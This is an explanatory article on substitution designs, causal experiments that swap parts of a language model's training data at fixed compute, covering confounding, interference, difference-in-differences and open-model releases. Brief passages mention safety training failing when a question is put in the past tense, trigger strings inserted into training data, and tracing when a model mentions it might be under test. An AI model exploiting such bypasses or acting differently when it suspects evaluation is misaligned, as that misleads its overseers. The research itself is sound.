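# Substitution designs for causal experiments on training data in language models

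## Training data as a cause of model behaviour

A substitution design is an experiment that replaces part of a language model's training data with other data while keeping the number of tokens and training steps the same. Researchers compare the resulting model with one trained on the original data and attribute the difference in behaviour to the swap.

Suppose a team wants to find out how ten articles about a newly invented chess opening affect a model. It trains one model in the ordinary way, which is the control run. For the treated run, it repeats the training with the same settings but replaces ten web pages of the same length (the displaced data) with the ten articles (the inserted data). If the second model can answer questions about the opening and the first cannot, the articles are the likely reason. The comparison is always relative to the displaced data, so if the ten pages were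 also about chess, the swap removed some chess text as well as adding some. The team may also leave a few more articles on the opening out of both runs, as withheld data, to check how much the treated model improves on similar text that it never trained on.

The effect of particular training data on a model matters both in legal and regulatory disputes and in research on model behaviour. Copyright holders and regulators increasingly ask whether a company trained on particular texts. In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) note that guidance from data-protection authorities now emphasizes attacks on a model as a test of what it leaks. Memorization, the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it, underlies these disputes. Researchers also ask how training data affects a model's factual knowledge and bias. In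 *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mention certain professions, to test whether pairings of profession and pronoun produce gender bias.

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise developers for mostly patching unwanted behaviour after the fact instead of asking how training produced it. They add that patches such as safety training can fail when a user merely puts a question in the past tense. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) treat the origin of behaviour as a question of accountability, such as whether a harmful racial bias came from pretraining, which is the main training, or from fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts the model afterwards.

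### How training works

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that start out random. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the text in the training data.

The training software cuts documents into tokens, packs the tokens into sequences of a fixed length and groups the sequences into batches. For each batch it computes a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One such shift is a step. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write it as

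θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, Bₜ for the batch at step t, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the shift. Recent language models usually make a single pass through their data, so a document that occurs once in the corpus gets one chance to act on the weights.

A single document seems to have little chance of affecting a model, because it makes up so little of the training data. OLMo 2 1B is a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which has released its training data and intermediate states. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, the model goes through a shorter stage called mid-training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran that stage with some of the data replaced. It has 23,852 steps, each on 512 sequences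 of 4,096 tokens, or about 50 billion tokens in all. A document that fills one sequence therefore supplies 1/512 of the data for a single step and roughly one part in 12 million of the data for the stage. Batches can be larger. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on AI2's next generation of models, was pretrained on 4,194,304 tokens per batch, twice as many as in OLMo 2 1B's mid-training.

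The learning rate changes during a run according to a schedule. In OLMo 2's mid-training it falls linearly to zero, so a batch near the end moves the weights much less than a batch near the beginning. But the later batch also has less training after it to overwrite its effect.

Real training software adds momentum and weight decay to the formula above. In the version of momentum that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the program updates the weights using a running total of past gradients, in which older gradients shrink a little at every step, instead of the newest gradient alone. Each batch therefore contributes to updates for some steps after it is processed. Weight decay moves every weight slightly towards zero.

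A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. To resume training as if it had never stopped, a team also needs the optimizer state, meaning the running total and any similar quantities that the program carries from step to step. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that with the checkpoint, the optimizer state and the exact order of the batches, researchers can return to the checkpoint, change the batches that follow and continue training from there.

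The last factor is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce somewhat different models. AI2 ran the mid-training of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice, with different seeds for the data order, and averaged the weights of the two resulting models.

### Two outcomes and one model

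Statisticians describe cause and effect with potential outcomes, where Y(1) is the outcome with a treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces this notation to Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments. For training data, the treatment is inclusion in the training set. Y(1) might be the log-probability that a model gives to a document after training on it, and Y(0) the log-probability that the same model would have given if the document had been left out. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but training one model gives only Y(1) or Y(0), not both.

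A doctor cannot give a patient a drug, then go back in time and withhold it. Model training comes closer to allowing this comparison, because a team that has the checkpoint, optimizer state, data order and seed can go back and repeat the steps without a particular document. Most teams cannot afford to do this. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that the ideal experiment is too expensive at the scale of the largest models, so every practical design approximates it and relies on extra assumptions.

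As Nadkarni and colleagues stress, a property of the training data counts as a cause if changing it measurably changes the model's behaviour. It need not be the only cause, and removing it need not make the behaviour disappear.

Somebody still has to say which effect they mean. The estimand is the exact quantity that an experiment tries to estimate, and a single document offers several candidates. Lesci and colleagues choose an average over the documents in one batch:

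τ(g, c) = E[Y(g) − Y(∞)]

Y(g) is the log-probability of a document at checkpoint c after the model trains on it at step g, and Y(∞) is what that log-probability would have been if the model had never trained on the document. Both are defined for one model with one data order. Other researchers train many models with different seeds and average over them, which gives the effect for a training recipe but is less informative about any one model. Biderman and colleagues warn that published work often confuses the effect for a recipe with the effect for a single model.

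Replacing the treatment with a cheaper one can also change the estimand. Privacy studies often fine-tune a finished model on the test documents for several passes because pretraining it again would cost too much. König and colleagues argue that this tends to overstate how much the model would leak after a single pass over those documents in pretraining.

Confounding is the most common reason that a comparison gives the wrong answer. A confounder influences, or at least correlates with, both the choice of training data and the behaviour under study. For example, tests for memorization usually treat Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as training documents and articles from after that date as documents the model was not trained on, then check whether the model predicts the older ones better. But older and newer articles also differ in topic and style. Banaei and colleagues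 cite earlier work in which simple classifiers with no access to the model told the two groups apart better than the published tests did.

Calendar time similarly confounds comparisons between whole models. Newer models have newer architectures, but their developers have also tuned the data more closely to the benchmarks, so the architecture may contribute little to a better score.

Random assignment makes a document's inclusion in training independent of its other properties. Banaei and colleagues paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin for each pair to decide which document went into training. Style and topic may still differ within a pair, but over thousands of pairs, any average difference between the included and excluded documents is due to chance.

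Assigning items by coin flip does not prevent interference, the effect of one item's inclusion on the outcome for another. Standard methods assume that there is none. Vaccination violates this assumption because vaccinated people lower the risk for their unvaccinated neighbours. Training violates it too, because every document acts on the same weights. In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers in physics, computer science and other fields became more predictable in the treated run even when neither run had trained on them. They gained 0.042 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm of a probability. The inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their withheld partners. A researcher who compared the two models only on the inserted papers would have attributed to each paper an effect that came largely from the others.

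Even and colleagues classify the common ways of testing for memorization by whether they have interference or confounding. Training a new model for each random assignment amounts to a randomized trial, but is very expensive. Making many random assignments within a single training run is a trial with interference. A comparison after the fact, on a model that somebody else trained, has both interference and confounding.

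### What frequency counts leave open

Anyone with access to a model's training corpus can count how often a fact occurs and check whether the model gets it right, without running an experiment. The two are strongly correlated. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The multilingual model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of the questions correctly when its corpus held about ten such documents and more than 55% when it held about 10,000.

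*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.93, across twelve languages, between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo 7B recalled it. Frequency predicted the recall of single facts less well. With the best cutoff for each language, frequency alone separated recalled from unrecalled facts with 84% accuracy in Greek but only 60% in Spanish. The model also recalled some rare facts in languages other than English, apparently because the English versions were common, which is another example of interference, here between languages.

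But the frequency of these facts on the web was not randomly assigned, and frequent facts tend to be about famous things. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The counts had an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with Wikipedia page views. The correlation is this high partly because the sample included only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent names of each type. It was 0.41 among the frequent names and 0.10 among the rare ones. Still, fame and frequency clearly rise together over the whole range, and famous things also have a great deal of related text written about them.

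To check their method, Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents that their software had matched to questions. About 40% contained nothing relevant to the question, so the number of matched documents partly measures how much people write about the two names in the question and its answer.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones, and that ordinary evaluation confounds popularity with question difficulty and answer plausibility.

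Simplicity is harder to separate from repetition. A fact repeated on thousands of pages may also be short and easy to learn, such as the name of a capital city, in which case repetition gets credit that belongs to the fact's simplicity. Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to test whether rare questions are simply harder, and people did best on the questions with few relevant documents. This is limited evidence against the objection, because the people had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them, and how hard a fact is to find on a page is a poor guide to how hard it is to store in a model's weights. Kandpal and colleagues also suspect that articles on rare subjects are shorter and so easier to search.

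A fact that appears in 10,000 documents has probably been paraphrased in many ways, and that variety may matter separately from the number of documents. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the open Qwen3 family on invented facts. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

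The team graded every answer both leniently, accepting any reply that stated the fact, and strictly, accepting only the conclusion that the question asked for. After plain repetition, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the models could often recite a fact that they could not apply. After varied training, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetition to 192 steps did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) controlled how varied the training contexts were and found a related failure. When variety was extremely low, longer training mostly did not fix poor recall of facts. Neither set-up is ordinary pretraining, but both show that the number of times a fact appears in training can stand in for something else, such as the variety of contexts it appears in.

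Statistical methods can correct for measured confounders. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. Without retraining any models, they concluded that the number of times two names occur together influences a model's answers. The approach cannot correct for unmeasured confounders, and König and colleagues note that observational data alone cannot show whether any remain.

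More data does not correct for confounding either. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that sends harder questions to its larger model. The larger model therefore looks worse in the logs than it is, and a longer log would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Kandpal and colleagues acknowledged that unknown confounders might explain their correlations, so they ran a retraining ablation, in which they deleted the relevant documents and trained a model again. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. However, the deletion removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by a corresponding number of steps. A substitution design avoids this difference by replacing the deleted documents with other data. Influence functions use gradients, rather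 than a second training run, to predict how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. A datamodel is a regression, fitted to many retrained models, that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set.

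## How data is swapped while compute stays fixed

### Rebuilding a run and changing part of it

A team starts by choosing a training run whose data order it can rebuild. Anyone with the corpus, the code and the seed can usually work out which sequence went into which batch. AI2 ran OLMo 2 1B's mid-training with three seeds and released the results. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt the data order for seed 42 and used AI2's model from that run as the control, so they only had to train the treated model.

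The published account of a run can be wrong, so it makes sense to replay part of the run before changing any data. Pythia, an older family of open models from EleutherAI, includes a 2.8-billion-parameter model that was supposed to have been trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large text collection. The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes attempts to reproduce the model's published checkpoints. The results suggest that EleutherAI used the standard Pile, which contains duplicates. If so, a team that swapped documents in the deduplicated version would have compared its treated run with a control run on a different corpus. Gradient accumulation, the number of smaller pieces into which the software divides a batch before each update, had the largest effect on how closely the replays matched the published checkpoints.

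The team then loads a checkpoint together with its optimizer state, because otherwise momentum would restart from zero. Released checkpoints may be too far apart for a small experiment. Nadkarni and colleagues loaded OLMo 2 7B at step 2,000 and trained it on the original data for 150 steps to make their own control checkpoint. They then went back to step 2,000 and trained on the altered data for the same 150 steps.

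Next, the team marks the slots to change. A slot is one sequence's position in the rebuilt order. Banaei and colleagues marked 24,081 of the 12,212,224 slots in the mid-training stage, spread over the whole run except the first and last 1%. They filled these slots with the inserted data, never putting two copies of a document in the same batch, and left the other slots unchanged.

Checking the swapped data is important because a bug that shifted every later sequence by one place would make the two models differ for reasons unrelated to the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues compared every inserted sequence with a fixed list and spot-checked the unchanged sequences before training and each time they resumed it. After training, an independent audit confirmed the data order and the position of the inserted text.

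The training settings have to match as well. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B from its original random weights, with the original batches and learning-rate schedule, but replaced 1.8% of the data. They had enough compute for only 100,000 steps, far fewer than in AI2's run, so they lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. AI2's model had not had this cool-down by step 100,000, so it would have been a poor control. They therefore took AI2's checkpoint from step 90,000 and gave it the same cool-down on unmodified data.

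Finally, the team trains to the next checkpoint or to the end of the run. Stopping after 150 steps takes little compute and measures the immediate effect of a swap. Banaei and colleagues trained to the end of the stage, which shows how much of the effect remains in the finished model. Even exact repeats of a run differ slightly on parallel hardware, so the difference between a single pair of runs includes some noise.

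### Adding, deleting and substituting

A training run of 1,000 steps with 256 sequences per batch uses 256,000 sequences. To measure the effect of a particular set of 2,560 sequences, which is 1% of the data and fills ten batches, a team can add the set to the corpus, delete it from the corpus, or substitute it for other sequences.

Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero, the team adjusts the schedule to the length of the run, and all the changes come before the original 500th batch.

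| Change | Sequences | Steps | Learning rate at the original 500th batch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 256,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% of peak |
| Add 2,560 | 258,560 | 1,010 | 49.5% of peak |
| Delete 2,560 | 253,440 | 990 | 50.5% of peak |
| Substitute 2,560 | 256,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% of peak |

Adding or deleting data therefore changes both the number of updates and how strongly each later batch affects the weights. Keeping the original 1,000-step schedule doesn't solve this, because the longer run would process its last ten batches at a learning rate of zero, so they wouldn't change the weights, and the shorter run would stop before the learning rate reached zero.

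Adding data can also change which sequences share a batch. Adding ten complete batches leaves the original ones intact, but scattering the new sequences through the corpus moves every later sequence back one place for each insertion. With 256 sequences per batch, after 128 insertions half of each later batch comes from the preceding original batch. Software that reshuffles the enlarged corpus will usually produce a different order, even with the same seed. Because each update follows the average gradient of a batch, these changes make the treated run differ from the control run much as a run with a different data order would.

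A difference of ten steps in a thousand could matter, because the effect of the added text may be just as small. The problem is obvious with large changes, such as Kandpal and colleagues' deletion of about 30% of a corpus.

Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, faced this problem when testing whether images help small models learn language. Their text-only models trained on 100 million words of text, while their multimodal models trained on 50 million words of text and 50 million words of image captions. To measure the effect of the captions without the images, they also trained a control on the text and captions alone, packed into fixed-length blocks. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, this control scored 70.56%, compared with 75.21% for the text-only baseline.

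Both models trained on a billion words, counting repeats, but the packed control made 6,221 updates and the baseline made 6,827. The counts differ because Hotta and colleagues fixed the number of words rather than tokens, and the captions apparently need fewer tokens per word. Each update covered 512 blocks of up to 512 tokens, so the packed control processed roughly 1.63 billion tokens and the baseline roughly 1.79 billion. The packed control's lower score could be due to the captions, to having 9% fewer updates, or to both, and Hotta and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not isolate the data.

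The standard multimodal model, by contrast, kept every caption as a separate sequence. Because captions are short, it needed 13,895 updates to get through the same number of words. Hotta and colleagues tied the learning rate to the number of words processed instead of the number of steps, so that all models had the same learning rate after the same amount of text. This correction is sensible, but the models still differed in the number of updates.

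### Equal tokens, equal steps and equal arithmetic

Researchers often describe two runs as matched without saying in what respect. They can match in steps (the number of weight updates), tokens (the amount of text) or floating-point operations (the amount of arithmetic) and still differ in the other two.

*CausalNTP* (2026) trains a model on school mathematics problems with extra text at the start or end of each question. With this extra text, the model processes more tokens in the same number of steps. The experiment therefore included a second baseline, which trained on the original questions for 154 steps to match the larger token count.

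Only the worked solutions counted towards the loss in that experiment, so the extra text added tokens for the model to process but none for it to learn to predict. Fine-tuning on questions and answers often computes the loss this way. A swap at that stage should therefore match the number of answer tokens as well as the total number of tokens.

Models trained on identical text can still differ in compute. Hotta and colleagues compared an ordinary 12-layer model with a looped model that applies its 12 layers four times. The text-only versions of both have about 97 million parameters, but the looped one uses four times as much compute per token in those layers. It scored about one point higher on BLiMP, a difference that was indistinguishable from chance with three seeds. It scored 5.4 points higher than a 48-layer model that uses the same compute per token.

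A substitution that fills each slot completely keeps all three quantities equal if the model, sequence length and batch size stay the same. A sequence of 4,096 tokens takes essentially the same amount of arithmetic whether it contains a physics paper or a recipe. However, if the software stops the model from connecting separate documents within a sequence, the amount of arithmetic can depend on where the documents begin and end.

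### How much text to replace at once

The smallest practical change is to edit a few tokens in place. Nadkarni and colleagues' pronoun swaps changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents in a stretch of training but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. The rest of each document stayed the same, so there is little doubt about which feature caused any change in the model. But such a small edit may have no measurable effect.

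Editing a small share of tokens can change overall word frequencies more than replacing a much larger share. Nadkarni and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of word frequencies are identical and 1 when they share no words. It was 0.021 when they edited 0.6% of the tokens and 0.017 when they replaced whole documents that made up 8.5% of the tokens. The edits all changed pronouns, which are very common, in the same direction.

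Replacing one document with another is the more common approach. In Nadkarni and colleagues' factual experiments, the new document had the same number of tokens as the old one in more than 96% of cases. When it was a few tokens too long, they shifted the rest of the sequence right and cut off the end. This slightly alters the neighbouring text but keeps the change within one sequence.

To keep compute fixed, a swap has to match the number of tokens removed, not the number of documents. In one stretch of OLMo 2 1B's training, the documents that mentioned either name in a target fact made up 35% of all documents but 50% of the tokens, because long documents have more chances to mention any particular name. Replacing them with the same number of average-length documents would shorten the run.

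Banaei and colleagues placed each document in as many consecutive 4,096-token slots as it needed, and kept the original text in any space left over in the last slot. A paper of 10,000 tokens, for example, takes three slots, which hold 12,288 tokens, so the last 2,288 tokens are original text. Over the whole experiment, the inserted documents filled 67.3 million of the 98.6 million tokens in the changed slots, so almost a third of the text in those slots was still the original.

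Each inserted document also began at the start of a slot, while a document in ordinary training may begin anywhere in a sequence. Banaei and colleagues divided the documents the same way when they tested the model. They note that this makes the effect of training easier to detect than for a naturally packed document.

At the other extreme, a team can replace a whole batch. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this nine times, at intervals of 10,000 steps, to study how models forget. Replacing a whole batch leaves every other batch unchanged, so the entire difference between the runs enters at a known step. But each batch held about two million tokens, so the experiment measures the combined effect of many documents.

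### What goes in and what comes out

A swap measures the effect of the inserted data relative to the displaced data. If Y(A) is the outcome when the marked slots hold text A, and Y(B) is the outcome when they hold text B, the experiment estimates

Y(A) − Y(B)

A substitution design can't estimate the effect of training data A compared with nothing. Leaving A's slot empty would also change the training, because in a batch of 256 sequences, the other 255 would each count for 1/255 of the average gradient instead of 1/256.

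When the question is about new text, the team chooses what to displace. When the question is about text already in the corpus, it chooses a filler to put in its place. Either choice determines the comparison, and it can determine the sign of the answer. For any third text R,

Y(A) − Y(B) = [Y(A) − Y(R)] − [Y(B) − Y(R)]

so A can be better than R and still look harmful if B is better than A. Take the ten articles on a chess opening, with invented numbers. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of chess questions correctly when the slots hold ordinary web pages, 46% when they hold the articles, and 50% when they hold chapters from a good chess textbook. The articles raise accuracy by 6 points relative to the web pages and lower it by 4 points relative to the textbook. Both estimates are correct.

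Hotta and colleagues trained a looped model on text, captions and images, and it scored 3.86 points lower on BLiMP than the same model trained on text alone. Most of this drop came from the change of text and batching. A control trained on the same text and captions, in the same batches but without the images, scored 5.71 points below the text-only model, so adding the images raised the score by 1.85 points. The images helped in all three seeds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.67 to 5.37, so the benefit is uncertain.

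Hotta and colleagues kept the first 50 million words of the corpus in file order, so the displaced text was also far from a random sample. The share of CHILDES, a collection of conversations with young children, rose from 28.4% to 56.8% of the ordinary text, while film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and the Switchboard telephone conversations disappeared entirely. The experiment therefore compared captions with those particular sources, and displacing text at random might have given a different result.

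Random text from the same distribution is usually the best filler for estimating what would have happened if a developer had left a document out, because the developer would probably have trained on a little more of everything else. OLMo 2's pretraining data makes such filler easy to get, since AI2 shuffled all 3.9 trillion tokens before training. Bordt and Pawelczyk used the first 210 billion, which left more than 3.6 trillion tokens of comparable text. Random filler can still reintroduce the removed text, so when they removed 1,000 memorized passages, they also searched for those passages in the replacements and in the data for their other experiments.

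Replacing the removed documents with matched ones tests a narrower question. To find out whether a model learns that Paris is the capital of France from texts that mention both names, researchers could replace those texts with others about different capitals. The treated run would still contain plenty of text about capitals, but less about this one. Nadkarni and colleagues tried this kind of filler and found that it reduced accuracy about as much as random documents did. Apparently, general text about the same kind of fact could not replace text about the specific pair of names. Trying two fillers is a useful check because a result that holds for both is less likely to be caused by the choice of filler.

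Replacing a document with an edited version of itself narrows the question further, to the effect of the edited feature when the rest of the text stays the same. Using the displaced documents in other ways, such as comparing them with the inserted ones, raises separate questions.

Replacing data with text from another source changes the most at once. Of the 67.3 million tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted, 60.8 million came from arXiv papers, so their treated run received more academic writing and less of the ordinary mid-training mixture, regardless of any individual paper's effect. Of the 3.7 billion tokens that Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted, about 2.6 billion came from the original distribution, 904 million came from other datasets or were written by language models, and 250 million were unusual, such as trigger strings and tokens with added noise. This breakdown is a better guide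 than the total to how far the two runs differ.

### What a release has to include

Outsiders need the checkpoint, the optimizer state, the ordered data, the code and the settings, including the learning-rate schedule. Many releases described as open lack some of these.

The materials released with OLMo 2 were enough for all three experiments on its training described here. Bordt and Pawelczyk have also released a Python package for swapping training data in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Olmo 3 allows similar experiments on fine-tuning. An outside group, cbai-eval-awareness, reran the first 100 steps of fine-tuning for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in AI2's original data order and released the checkpoints as *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. The group used them to trace when the model begins to mention that it might be in a test.

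Pythia provides tools for rebuilding its data order. According to the model card for *pythia 70m*, EleutherAI trained all the models on the same data in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and 11 more from the first 512 steps. The shared order lets a team swap the same document into the same slot for models of different sizes. The problem with the 2.8-billion-parameter model is a reason to replay each model first.

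A release labeled "fully open" may not include everything needed for an exact swap. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses the label for a release with data mixtures, settings, code and checkpoints from every major stage of training. These let others train a similar model, but a data mixture gives only the proportions of the sources. An exact swap also requires the order of the batches and the optimizer state.

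*SwaFlow* (2026) accompanies a suite of ordinary language models and flow models, which learn to turn random noise into text. The release includes 386 checkpoints that restore the optimizer, the schedule and the position in the data exactly. They don't restore the random-number generator, so a resumed flow model receives different noise from the original run. A team studying a flow model should therefore also resume the control run with the same new noise, instead of using the published model as the control. For most of training, the checkpoints are 40 billion tokens apart, so an experiment shorter than that would need its own control checkpoint.

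The most complete release is *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn. It includes the full pretraining data, every intermediate checkpoint, the code and a tool for auditing the run. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which parallel processors add numbers can slightly change a model. Gensyn fixed that order, so anyone can repeat a training step on different hardware and get exactly the same weights. This lets a team check that the control run used the published data. For Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, that check took a series of approximate reproductions.

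## Removed data as the control group

The text that a swap removes from training is still useful for measurement. If a team chose it at random, it shows how well the treated model predicts ordinary training text that it never trained on. The control run did train on this text, so comparing the two runs on it gives a second measurement of what training does. If the removed text looks like the source of some behaviour, the team can also check whether a model trained without it still shows that behaviour.

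### Displaced text as a held-out set

Suppose a team can do only one training run. Before training, it removes 2,000 random documents from the corpus, replaces them with fresh text and keeps the removed documents for comparison. After training, it computes the model's average log-probability for the removed documents and for 2,000 random documents that stayed in. The only systematic difference between the two groups is that the model trained on one of them, so the difference between the averages estimates how much training on a document changes its log-probability, on average.

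A validation set, the text that developers hold back to monitor training, can also serve as a control group, but developers often prepare it differently from the training set. Lesci and colleagues point out that some developers remove duplicates from the training set but not from the validation set, while others validate on deliberately difficult text. Randomly displaced documents avoid this problem because they passed through the same filters as the documents that stayed.

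If the corpus contains another copy of a displaced document, the model still trains on that text and the comparison understates the effect, so researchers have to search the rest of the corpus for copies. They also have to compare the displaced documents with documents that stayed in, rather than with the inserted ones, unless the inserted ones come from the same distribution. If they replaced web pages with physics papers and compared the two, a difference would partly reflect that physics papers are harder or easier to predict than web pages.

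Training on the rest of the corpus interferes with the comparison by making the displaced documents more predictable. But it does the same for the documents that stayed in, so on average the shared improvement cancels, leaving the extra effect of a document's own inclusion. König and colleagues note that single-run designs like this one are also limited to estimating an average over many documents and can't determine the effect for any particular one.

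### Comparing changes instead of levels

A team studying a finished model usually can't choose what to hold out and has to use whatever validation data exists. In 2024, Lesci and colleagues adapted difference-in-differences, a method from economics, for this situation. Their method needs only the saved checkpoints of one run, the order of the training data and text the model never trained on.

Let Ȳ(g, c) be the average log-probability, at checkpoint c, of text that the model trained on at step g. Let Ȳ(∞, c) be the average for the held-out text at the same checkpoint. The simple estimator is the difference between the two:

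Ȳ(g, c) − Ȳ(∞, c)

This is correct on average if the training text and the held-out text come from the same distribution. The difference-in-differences estimator also uses the checkpoint just before the model trained on the text:

[Ȳ(g, c) − Ȳ(g, g−1)] − [Ȳ(∞, c) − Ȳ(∞, g−1)]

For example, suppose a batch has an average log-probability of −2.70 nats per token just before the model trains on it and −2.60 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the held-out text goes from −2.75 to −2.72. The simple estimator gives 0.12, but 0.05 of that difference existed before the model trained on the batch. The batch improved by 0.10 and the held-out text by 0.03, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 0.07.

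The method assumes that if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's average log-probability would have changed by the same amount as the held-out text's. This assumption is called parallel trends. The held-out text may be harder or easier to predict than the batch, as long as the difference between them would have stayed constant. The assumption fails if, for example, the held-out text contains more source code than the batch and the model is improving at code faster than at prose. The held-out text's log-probability then rises more than the batch's would have without training on it, so the estimated effect is too low.

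A second assumption, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. An earlier copy of the same text can violate this assumption by raising the score at step g−1 and hiding part of the effect. Lesci and colleagues used models trained on a deduplicated corpus to reduce this risk.

Comparing changes also tends to reduce noise, because a text that is hard to predict at one checkpoint is usually hard to predict at the next. If scores have variance σ² at each checkpoint and correlation ρ between the two, the variance of a change is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The change is therefore less noisy than a single score when ρ is above 0.5, and has a fifth of the variance when ρ is 0.9.

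### What the method found in Pythia

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because of doubts about its data order. They used the versions trained for about one and a half passes over 207 billion tokens of deduplicated text. The main analysis covers the first pass, which ends at step 95,000.

Pythia has no official validation set, but its developers confirmed that they had not trained on the Pile's validation set. Lesci and colleagues took 2,000 sequences from that set as the control group. They also sampled 14,300 training sequences, 100 from each stretch of 1,000 steps, and computed the log-probability of every sequence at every checkpoint. Since the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, they treated all the batches between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the same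 time. The first measurement therefore came, on average, about 500 steps after the model trained on a sequence, when some forgetting could already have happened.

The immediate effect of training on a text was larger early in the run than late and roughly followed the learning rate. The effect then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Effects were stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect. By the end of the first pass, the effect of many earlier batches was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the most recent batches had the largest effects. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers who want to train on a text without having the model memorize it should put it early in the run.

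The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those from the 12-billion-parameter model well. Results from the two smallest models were less predictive, possibly because their training was unstable. Log-probability revealed small effects that mostly did not show up in token accuracy, the share of tokens that the model ranks first.

This is still the clearest demonstration that one finished training run contains enough information for a causal estimate. But it covers only one family of English-language models, which were a year old in 2024, and later work has changed how its results should be interpreted.

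The finding about data order has held up in part. In the 2023 paper that introduced Pythia, Stella Biderman and colleagues found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorization. Biderman and colleagues now write that data seen later in training influences the model more. However, this effect depends on the learning-rate schedule. When Banaei and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B until the learning rate reached zero, early and late documents had similar effects on the final model. Pythia's learning rate had completed only about three-quarters of its decay by step 95,000, so the last batches before that step still changed the weights appreciably.

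König and colleagues consider parallel trends more plausible than the assumption that training and validation text are interchangeable. They are more concerned about interference, which they say has received little discussion. If training on one batch raises the scores of other training text more than those of the validation text, the method counts the difference as memorization. Researchers cannot check for this directly with a single run.

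The biggest change since 2024 is that teams can, in practice, do a second training run of a model like OLMo 2 without the inserted text and observe the result, instead of inferring it from a trend.

### Measuring the effect twice with two runs

With two runs, every text has a score in each. Call the treated run's average log-probability minus the control run's the gap. For the inserted data, which only the treated run trained on, the gap consists of the effect of training on that data plus any shift that affects text in general:

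gap(inserted) = effect(inserted) + shift

The shift can come from related documents in the swap, or from small differences in hardware and software between the runs.

For the displaced data the comparison runs backwards. Only the control run trained on it, so the effect of training raises the control run's score and enters the gap with a minus sign:

gap(displaced) = −effect(displaced) + shift

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the shift and leaves the sum of two effects:

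gap(inserted) − gap(displaced) = effect(inserted) + effect(displaced)

If the gap is +0.05 nats per token on the inserted data and −0.03 on the displaced data, the average effect is half the difference between the two gaps, or 0.04. If the two effects are equal, the shift is the average of the two gaps, or 0.01. Using only the inserted data would have given an effect of 0.05, and using only the displaced data would have given 0.03.

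Two equations can't determine three unknown quantities. The same gaps would result from an effect of 0.06 on the inserted data, an effect of 0.02 on the displaced data and a shift of −0.01. Withheld data settles the matter because neither run trained on it, so its gap contains only the shift:

gap(withheld) = shift

Subtracting this from the gap on the inserted data gives the effect for the inserted data alone. Banaei and colleagues used this comparison. The invented scores below illustrate how the three sets are related.

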